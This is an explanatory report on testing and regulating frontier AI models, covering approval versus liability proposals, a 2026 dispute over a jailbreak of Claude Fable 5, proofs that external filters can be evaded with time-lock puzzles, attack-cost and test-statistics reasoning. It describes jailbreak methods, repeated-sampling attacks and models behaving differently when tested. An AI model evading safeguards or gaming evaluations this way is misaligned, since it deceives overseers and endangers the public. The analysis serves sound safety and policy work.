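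Testers could discourage this by not announcing which areas they will test, but penalties would then have to be larger. In the earlier example, the $20 million safeguard was worth buying because the developer was certain to face the test and would lose $100 million if blocked. If testers choose one of five areas at random, the safeguard for each area saves an expected $6 million instead of $30 million. The developer would protect all five only if it stood to lose more than about $333 million from a block.

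IIHS changed car design with published ratings alone, because poor ratings reduce sales. The US government gives up this pressure by keeping its AI test results secret. FAR.AI's leaderboard is an attempt to supply it, but ratings will probably work less well for jailbreaks than for crashes. A car buyer may die in a badly designed car, whereas a company that buys an AI model will rarely be the victim when a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack, so it has less reason to pay for stronger safeguards. Ratings might work better for behaviour tests, since a model that deceives its users or deletes their files harms the customer directly.

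Testing an AI model is also harder than crash-testing a car, because people who want to misuse the model will deliberately look for its weaknesses, while most car crashes are accidents.

### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Many proposals for AI vetting borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation. The regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company can sell it. Because the company needs this permission, the regulator can insist on good tests.

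This works for drugs partly because the approved molecule is the same one that was tested, so regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. A developer or customer can change what an AI model is likely to do by retraining it or connecting it to new tools. The regulator then has to decide how much change makes it a new product. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers already adjust their models almost weekly. He would regulate the company and its safety practices instead of each model.

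Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. They have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate how often a drug will cause it. AI testers may be able to name a type of harm but not estimate its probability, and there may be other harms nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the period before the 2008 crisis, when financial regulators' stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

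Regulators can also see less of AI development than of drug development. Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and registration with the government, so a company would struggle to hide one. An AI developer can test a model privately and report only some of the results. Bank regulators deal with secretive companies too, but US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners as of May 2022, and AI has no comparable workforce of examiners. Even drug companies do not always do the follow-up studies they promise. One study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments.

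Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies renting it out may be able to detect the training, and the expense may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. They also point out that approval can exist alongside lawsuits and other regulation, as it does for drugs.

### Proposals and what failure would cost

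The main American proposals differ most in what happens to a developer whose model does badly.

**Voluntary testing** burdens the developer least. In May 2026, before the order, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed that CAISI test models with significant new hacking abilities for two or three weeks before general release. Ball and Frazier doubted that the president had the legal authority to require more. If CAISI found a serious threat, it would warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which could use an existing fund to help companies and local governments protect themselves. Developers would take part because they would not want to be blamed for a cyberattack after skipping the test, and because cooperation might prevent a mandatory regime.

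A review without consequences could reduce harm even if developers spent nothing extra on safeguards, since it would give defenders time to prepare. But it puts little pressure on developers. Hatheway objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that such a review is not meaningful oversight. She wanted universities and nonprofits to test models with their own computing power and stable funding, and to publish the results.

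The American scheme has had unpredictable consequences for developers. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to let the government approve access one customer at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The same month it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) says that this order followed another company's warning about a jailbreak it had found, not a systematic evaluation. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. Developers have reason to fear losing a whole product, but if they don't know what triggers such an order, they can't tell which safeguard would prevent it.

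**Mandatory review** would make the penalty large and more predictable. Sexton, writing for the think tank Third Way, proposes blocking the public release of any frontier model that fails its review. Decisions to block a model would have time limits and be reversible where possible. Reviewers would publish as much as they safely could, and organisations that defend critical infrastructure would get access first. This proposal comes closest to the $100 million case in the invented example.

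Vetting also gives a government more power to abuse. Sexton acknowledges that a future administration could block a model for reasons unrelated to safety, and that agencies like the FDA can take years over decisions that AI developers would want in weeks. CAISI would also need more than its present budget, which he puts at $15 million. He calls for at least $100 million a year.

**Licensed private verifiers** are meant to avoid some of these problems. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, the largest developers would have to hire independent, government-licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. Sexton points out that the bill does not require anyone to decide before release whether to block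 a model.

Ball's earlier version is optional. Developers that met the standards of a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over what users did with their models. Connecticut has enacted a weaker form as a pilot. Its law lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

The main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues. A verifier that refuses to pass a client may lose it to a more lenient one. In the invented example, a developer would have no reason to spend $20 million on a safeguard if it could get the same reduction in risk by switching to a more lenient verifier. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from a group that promotes the idea, replies that the government would set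 the safety standards and license the verifiers, so the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be separate. That helps only if the government checks the verifiers' work and takes licences away from the lenient ones. It would also help if the government assigned verifiers to developers, even if developers still paid them.

AI Frontiers would prefer to require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money, so it would have good reason to inspect carefully. Car insurers fund IIHS's crash tests for much the same reason. But car insurers have records of millions of crashes, whereas AI insurers do not yet have the data to set prices, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS also expects that private insurers could not absorb a catastrophe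 that hit many customers at once. It proposes a national database of AI incidents and a government backstop for the largest losses.

**Liability instead of approval** would leave release decisions with developers and make them pay for any harm afterwards. Lyons (2026) argues for this approach in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that developers know their models best and have reputations to protect. Court cases would gradually show which products and design choices cause injuries, and the industry could base its standards on that experience.

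Lawsuits work best when the company can pay for the damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the company can lose only the $1 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million. It would therefore turn down a $20 million safeguard that eliminated the danger.

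### False security and protection of incumbents

Lyons raises two objections to government approval that would also apply to some of the private schemes. The first is that a certificate gives people a false sense of security. He doubts that a government programme could certify a model as safe, because even developers with full access to their models cannot eliminate hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

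Lyons is right that certification couldn't guarantee safety, and customers who trust a model too much because it passed can cancel the benefit of the test. But he also accepts that certification can reduce some risks. A test can be useful without predicting every failure. IIHS cannot predict how a particular accident will go, but drivers of the cars it rates highly die less often. In reply, Sexton proposes treating approval as a judgement that may be wrong and continuing to check the model after release. Testers can also say exactly what they tried. FAR.AI, for example, states that its best results are not a certificate of safety and that it tested only a sample of possible attacks.

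Lyons's own example also supports testing. He praises Anthropic for restricting Mythos after its own tests, without a government order. This shows that a responsible developer can act on a test result, but not what a less careful one would do. Others want a mandatory rule for those less careful developers.

His second charge is that approval protects established companies from competition. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford compliance much more easily than a startup can, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Carpenter and Ezell's account of drug regulation partly supports this charge, because they find that the main cost of approval is the testing a company has to do beforehand.

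The usual reply is that the rules would apply only to frontier models, which already cost so much to train that few startups can build one. Sexton includes fair competition among his requirements and would define the covered models by the scale of their training and their capability. This answers the objection for now, but Ball warns that a fixed threshold will cover more and more companies as today's frontier abilities become cheap. Congress would have to keep raising the threshold or let an agency do it. But exempting companies just because they are small would be a mistake, because lawsuits are least likely to deter a small company with a dangerous model, which has the least to lose. If the government paid for the tests, as it does at CAISI, a startup would still have to fund its own safeguards but not the tests.

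## Why safeguards that pass testing still break

Spending more on safeguards makes them stronger, but UK AISI has still broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. This fragility has several causes, and more spending does not completely remove any of them.

### Where the fragility comes from

Developers train a language model to refuse to help with cyberattacks by using examples, rather than by writing a rule into it. The model first learns from an enormous amount of text, including much about hacking and chemistry. Developers then train it on requests it should refuse, and it learns to refuse similar ones.

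Dangerous knowledge usually stays in the network after safety training. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Sarah Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which a common training method taught a model to avoid toxic material without removing what it had learned. The paper also cites work suggesting that safety training often changes little beyond the first few words of a response.

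Classifiers learn from examples too. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5 model, the company collected forbidden conversations about hacking, then added imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most and attacks from its own automated attackers. More examples help, but the classifier still has to extrapolate when a request is unlike any of them.

There are also far too many possible inputs to test. Suppose only ten words could sensibly follow each word in a message, which is a big underestimate. There would still be 10²⁰ possible messages of twenty words, and 100,000 test prompts would cover one in a quadrillion of them. Testers do better than this suggests because a model usually responds similarly to similar prompts, but jailbreaks are exceptions to that pattern.

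Ordinary users rarely stumble on those exceptions, but attackers search for them. The developer must choose a defence before launch. An attacker can then try something, see whether the defence blocks it, and try something else. The developer can update its classifiers later, but attackers can study each update in the same way.

With hacking, even a safeguard that interpreted every prompt correctly could still make mistakes, because a request often doesn't reveal what the person wants the answer for. A security team looks for flaws in its company's code to repair them, and a criminal may ask the same question about the same code. Biology has a similar problem. Anthropic gives the example of designing the shells of viruses that deliver gene therapies, a skill that could also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

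### What testers found in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released one model in two versions on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive programme the company had started in April. Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, as it does for most requests about biology and chemistry.

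To test the hacking safeguards, Anthropic wrote a set of realistic attack tasks that its older models could usually complete. If Fable 5 failed one, it was therefore probably because the safeguards had worked, not because the model lacked the skill. Most of the testers worked from these tasks.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks; no reliable complete attack |
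| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days adapting one attack, five more seeking a universal jailbreak | One working browser exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | None |
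| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

The automated attacker had completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards and 73% on Opus 4.7, so Fable 5 was a large improvement.

The tests had weaknesses, most of which Anthropic listed itself. The largest test used a different model with similar protection. Bounty participants couldn't automate their attacks through a programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. UK AISI had little time to test and was still improving its attack when Anthropic released the model. It warned against treating the hours it spent as a measure of how strong the safeguards were.

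Anthropic therefore knew before launch that narrow jailbreaks existed and that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal one. On launch day, Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could stop them before anyone used them at scale.

The government had also tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in the Miami Herald. The June 2 executive order has no approval step, so any approval must have been informal.

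### The order of June 12

On June 11, two days after Fable 5 launched, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about the model. Nolan (2026) reported in *A warning from Amazon* that Amazon researchers had got it to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

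The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 the next afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from using either version of the model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everybody. The US government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use.

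David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. But a source close to the company told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that officials had given Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down and no details of the problem, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Both sides may be describing the same calls. A company with 90 minutes and no details would probably argue, and officials in a hurry might take that as a refusal.

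### How serious the bypass was

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, any customer could have gotten roughly the same abilities that Anthropic was reserving for its vetted partners. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the workaround, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had.

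Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and the flaws as minor and already known. The company later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

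Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic, which wanted its product back. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and concluded that the prompts supported defensive work. She isn't entirely independent, since Anthropic gave her the report. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. He organised an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed the letter, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

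Anthropic's account is better supported. The company named the models that had matched Fable 5, so others could check the claim. The officials quoted by Fox Business gave no example of an advanced ability that the bypass had unlocked, and Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government.

The two sides also disagreed about what standard developers should have to meet. Officials seem to have treated a single unfixed bypass as enough reason to withdraw a model. Anthropic replied that probably no developer could yet achieve perfect resistance, and that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Moussouris thought that any fix for even this one bypass would make the model less useful to defenders.

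### The fix and the return

Working closely with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so Moussouris was right about that drawback.

According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department acted.

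Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. According to DW, he said in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

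The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported. Other techniques might work better or worse against the new classifier, and Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks.

### What each side can take from the case

Sceptics of vetting can point to Fable 5. Specialists had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and the government had reportedly approved its release. Amazon still found a way past the safeguards, and within three days of launch the model was no longer available.

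Supporters of testing can reply that the results predicted this fairly well. Testers had found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one, and according to the better-supported account, Amazon's jailbreak was also narrow. Anyone who took the tests as a guarantee would have been wrong, but Anthropic had said at launch that it couldn't give one.

The government also has a reasonable argument. A credible company had warned officials about a model with exceptional hacking skills, and waiting for a full analysis could have given attackers more time. But the order also cut off people who were using the model to repair software, and according to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

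### What a filter cannot guarantee

Anthropic's belief that perfect resistance is out of reach was a practical judgement, but there is also a mathematical result for filters outside a model. Hamza relies on this kind of research to argue that protections added from outside do not hold.

Ball and colleagues imagine a powerful model that nobody trusts, and a filter that screens its prompts and takes less computation to run. The filter's designers can send the model as many prompts as they like during development, but the filter has no access to the model's internals. It has to let ordinary prompts through and block any that would lead to harm.

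Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which seal a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computing. The classic version, from 1996, requires the solver to calculate

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two large prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r*, take the remainder, and repeat this *t* times. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to shorten the calculation enormously. Sealing a message is therefore quick, but opening it is slow.

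Suppose a model uses 1,000 units of computing on each prompt and its filter uses 50. If a prompt hides a harmful request behind a puzzle that takes 500 units to solve, a model built to solve such puzzles can read the request, but the filter can't. The paper proves that the filter could not even tell that the prompt contains a puzzle. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts whose prompts no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones.

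The result depends on time-lock puzzles being as hard to solve as cryptographers believe. A quantum computer could break the 1996 version, but cryptographers have since built others on problems that may resist quantum computers.

Two further results apply to filters with much more computing power, including filters with more than the model itself. These results rely on more widely accepted assumptions, such as the existence of secure public-key encryption, but they require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or publish a key for attackers to use.

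Filters that check a model's answers have a similar limit when the harm is hard to recognise. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. In such cases there can be harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even a filter that uses more computing power than the model. The paper notes that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

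Together, these results rule out a general method for building an external filter that uses little compute and works on every possible model. They do not show that any model on sale has the weakness, because the models in the proofs are contrived. Ball and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that theoretical weaknesses have become real before. In 2016 a thief used a flaw that had seemed artificial to steal more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. This precedent is a good reason to take the results seriously, but it is weak evidence that attackers will exploit this particular weakness.

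The results also leave open what a safeguard could do with access to a model's internal activity. Fable 5's hacking safeguards have this access in their first stage, which passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier. In principle, this lets the safeguard use the model's own interpretation of a request, while an outside filter would have to interpret the request itself.

The paper concludes that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment, so a safe model needs good judgment of its own. The theorems are a reason to try building in that judgment, but they don't show that doing so would work. Current models learn their judgment from examples, and that learning is fragile too.

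Safeguards can help even though none is perfect. Anthropic's automated attacker beat the safeguards on both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but it completed less than a tenth as many tasks on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8.

### Measuring a safeguard by what an attack costs

If a sufficiently determined attacker can break every safeguard, asking whether a safeguard can be broken doesn't help a buyer or an official choose between two of them. The cost of breaking it is more informative. An attacker who cares only about money will try to break a safeguard when

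*G* − *A* > *K*

Here *G* is what the attacker expects to gain with the unlocked model, *A* is what they could gain with the best tool they already have, and *K* is the downside of breaking in, including the risk of getting caught.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal could make $20,000 with the unlocked model and $15,000 with a free one, so unlocking the better model is worth $5,000. If unlocking it takes a specialist ten days at $1,000 a day, the criminal won't pay the $10,000, but a group hoping to steal an extra $1 million would.

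The formula also shows why it mattered so much that weaker models could match Amazon's result. If a model anyone can use does the same job, *G* − *A* is zero, and an attacker gains nothing from the bypass, however easy it is.

Universal jailbreaks are more worrying because attackers can reuse them. If one costs $10,000 to find and works for 100 attacks, the cost is $100 per attack. Once somebody posts it online, the next attacker pays almost nothing. Making jailbreaks expensive to find therefore protects people only if the developer notices and blocks a jailbreak before it spreads. For this reason Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including that of business customers, although it admits the policy has hurt it with customers.

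After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
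- **Discoverability:** how easily somebody else could obtain it.

The first two determine how much an attacker gains, and the others largely determine how much effort the attack takes. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on capability gain. A shared scale could have made the two sides' argument in June more specific, though they would still have disagreed about the facts. The scale would be more credible if someone other than the developers did the scoring.

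The effort needed to break a safeguard is an imperfect measure of its strength. UK AISI's tests suggest that the best safeguards now take longer to break, but the time depends on which experts do the work and what they have tried before. The effort required can also fall after a test, because AI can do more and more of an attacker's work. Anthropic's own automated attacker, for example, was a version of Claude Opus 4.7.

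A high cost is also less reassuring when a single success could be catastrophic. Making ransomware ten times more expensive to produce should prevent many attacks, but the same increase in the cost of getting help with a biological weapon may not stop a government that wants one.

### What a stricter filter costs honest users

A classifier estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the developer sets the threshold for blocking it. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Because honest users vastly outnumber attackers, even a small rise in the false-alarm rate affects many people.

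Suppose that 100 of every million requests are malicious. The numbers are again invented.

| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious requests blocked | 95% | 99% |
| Share of honest requests blocked | 1% | 3% |
| Malicious requests blocked | 95 | 99 |
| Honest requests blocked | About 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The stricter filter stops four more malicious requests but also blocks about 20,000 more legitimate ones. This could be a good trade if each malicious request might help somebody shut down a hospital, but a terrible one if the attacker could get the same answer from a free model.

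Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, leaving what it calls a safety margin around the dangerous ones. An attacker with a minor jailbreak may then get answers to requests in that margin but not to the dangerous ones. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Most users would hardly notice, especially since Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked requests. But while a novelist might never trigger the classifiers, a biologist would lose Fable 5's help with most of a day's work.

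False alarms can also make people less safe, because security teams fix fewer flaws when a filter stops them from using the best model. Experts quoted by Axios feared that developers would respond to the June order by removing abilities that defenders already relied on, while Chinese developers and state-backed hackers kept theirs.

Developers can reduce this drawback by checking who is asking as well as what they ask. A vetted hospital security team can then get help that a stranger can't, even if both send the same request. Mythos 5 works this way, but whoever chooses the trusted users decides which defenders get help. The government let a set of US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 on June 26. When Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

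## How much a clean test record proves

In the private bug bounty on Claude Fable 5, outsiders made 2,000 submissions and found no jailbreak. A clean record like this puts an upper bound on a model's plausible failure rate, but the bound is higher than most people would guess.

### What a run of clean tests rules out

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of all conversations, and testers try *n* conversations picked at random. The chance that they see no failure is

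(1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting the chance of no failures in *n* tests to 5% and solving for the failure rate *p* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the model's true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. They can therefore treat 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the rate.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which would allow up to 30,000 failures over 100 million conversations. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the tests alone can't show that.

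| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

Whether 30,000 failures would matter depends on how harmful they are. A company could tolerate that many rude replies, but not that many sets of working instructions for a nerve agent.

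The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If a tester writes 100 requests and has a program paraphrase each one 100 times, the result is 10,000 prompts. But if the model responds the same way to every paraphrase of a request, those 10,000 prompts count as only about 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

The tests must also come from the same mix of conversations that the model will have in use. For the Fable 5 bounty, the rule would give a bound of 0.15% per attempt. But the participants couldn't automate their attacks, so the figure wouldn't hold for attackers who can.

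### Repeated attempts

Somebody who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker who tries 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 30,000 attempts, the chance is about 95%. An attacker can use a script to make that many attempts, though a person working by hand would give up long before then.

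Resending the same prompt can eventually get a harmful reply, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled many replies to the same prompts and found that some prompts the model nearly always refused occasionally produced useful instructions. Across enough prompts, the chance of at least one harmful reply could be high even though no single prompt worked often.

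By the same formula, if the developer closes the attacker's account after 100 attempts, the chance of success falls from 63% to about 1%. With 100 accounts, the attacker's chance returns to 63%, so the developer also has to make new accounts hard to open.

### How far a pass should change a belief

Testers usually have some idea of how likely a model is to have a serious flaw before they test it, and the results should raise or lower that estimate.

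Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of every 1,000 models have a serious flaw, and that a test catches 60% of the flawed models and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones.

| | Fail the test | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| 300 flawed models | 180 | 120 |
| 700 sound models | 35 | 665 |
| All 1,000 models | 215 | 785 |

Of the 785 models that pass, 120 are flawed, so a pass halves the probability of a serious flaw, from 30% to about 15%. That is real progress, but the remaining risk is still high. A fail is stronger evidence than a pass, because about 84% of the models that fail are flawed.

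A second test with the same accuracy would cut the 15% to about 7% if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it missed the same flaws, the figure would barely change. Outside evaluators are therefore most useful when they use their own methods instead of repeating the developer's tests.

In practice, nobody knows these percentages for a frontier model. Testers could estimate the detection rate by planting flaws in a model and counting how many a test detects, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

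In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers have tended to write as if their tests missed nothing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, published the paper. The reviewers examined the safety frameworks of five leading developers, in versions from 2023 to early 2025, and found that none adequately allowed for false negatives, or flaws that a test misses. For example, Google DeepMind described protections for models that "pose risks of severe harm". The reviewers would have replaced "pose" with "we assess to pose".

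Collman and colleagues want developers to publish probabilities for catastrophic failure, including failures nobody has thought of. The reviewers accept that these numbers would partly be guesses, but others can criticise and correct a published guess. They also believe that superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster. Many readers will reject that belief, but their point about false negatives holds whether or not it is correct.

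### Why software engineers stopped relying on tests alone

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Such a strict limit is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

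In 1993 the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm a similar standard by testing. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Testers with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would still expect to wait 114 years.

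Finding and repairing bugs doesn't solve this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first few bugs. But the remaining bugs appeared more and more rarely. If the trend had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

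Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a period of perfect operation should lead somebody to expect. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing, after a clean period *t₀*, is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one and only a 10% chance of another 9,000. By the same formula, someone who knew only that a chatbot had handled 10,000 conversations without a failure should give it about a 1 in 10,000 chance of handling the next 100 million without one.

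Real observers know something about the system besides its test record, and Littlewood and Strigini argued that most of the confidence in a very reliable product has to come from that knowledge. Engineers trust a new bridge partly because they understand the forces on it and have made it stronger than it needs to be. They also trust simple designs, and designs that differ little from a version with a long record.

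Frontier models offer little of this reassurance, because nobody fully understands how they produce their answers and each generation can do things the last one couldn't. A good track record also helps less than a developer might hope. If success and failure had seemed equally plausible at first, eight safe models in a row would justify only 90% confidence that the ninth is safe, and even that assumes the ninth resembles the others.

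Expert analysis can also mislead. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) still asks what regulators should make of intensive, expensive analyses that predict accidents will be extremely rare but "are so often wrong".

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli had also allowed for an exception. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can check it against the one in a billion standard in about 16 days.

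AI developers are closer to that exception than aircraft makers are, because they can run thousands of test conversations at once. A large company could run a few million tests. Judging the answers is harder, and Butler and Finelli noted that this often takes longer than running the program. Developers usually use another model to grade the answers, and its mistakes weaken the result. If the grader misses one failure in five, the upper bound after a clean run rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. If it can't recognise some kind of failure at all, no number of tests will reveal that kind.

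Most uses of AI don't need aviation's standard. A chatbot that misleads a user once in 100,000 replies may still be more reliable than the user's other sources. The old argument matters most for catastrophic harms, which a developer might want to promise will practically never happen. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described what might support such a promise. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called it an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

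### Deciding what counts as a failure

Testers have to agree on what a failure is before they can count failures. Engineers judge an autopilot against a specification, a document that sets out what the software must and must not do. Nobody has a complete specification for a general-purpose model, which people use for tasks as different as preparing tax returns and coping with grief.

A forum post, *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, argues that checking whether a model is safe is meaningless without an agreed standard. It gives the example of a metal rod that a manufacturer rates for a certain load and temperature range. If the rod bends within those limits, it has failed. AI testers check for many known problems, but they have no equivalent rating for what a model can safely do and where people shouldn't use it.

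Commenters on the post raised good objections. A rod is just as strong without a written standard. People can also recognise some dangers without a formal definition, so specialists learn something when they try hard to make a model do something dangerous and fail. The author eventually suggested a narrower version, that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect without saying what being unsafe in that respect would mean.

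The narrower version is convincing, and it changes how a customer should read a clean record. A customer learns very little from "The model passed its safety tests." "The model gave no usable instructions for any of 20 listed toxins in 10,000 attempts" is a claim others could check. Neither statement covers harms the testers didn't list.

### The gap between tests and use

Even a well-defined failure may be rare in tests but common in use. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls this the evaluation gap. The report, which more than 100 experts helped to write, gives several reasons for it.

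Many tests don't measure what they are meant to. In a multiple-choice exam, for example, a model can sometimes find the right answer through a shortcut, so its score overstates its ability. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Test scores can also miss problems that depend on how people use a model. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely changed.

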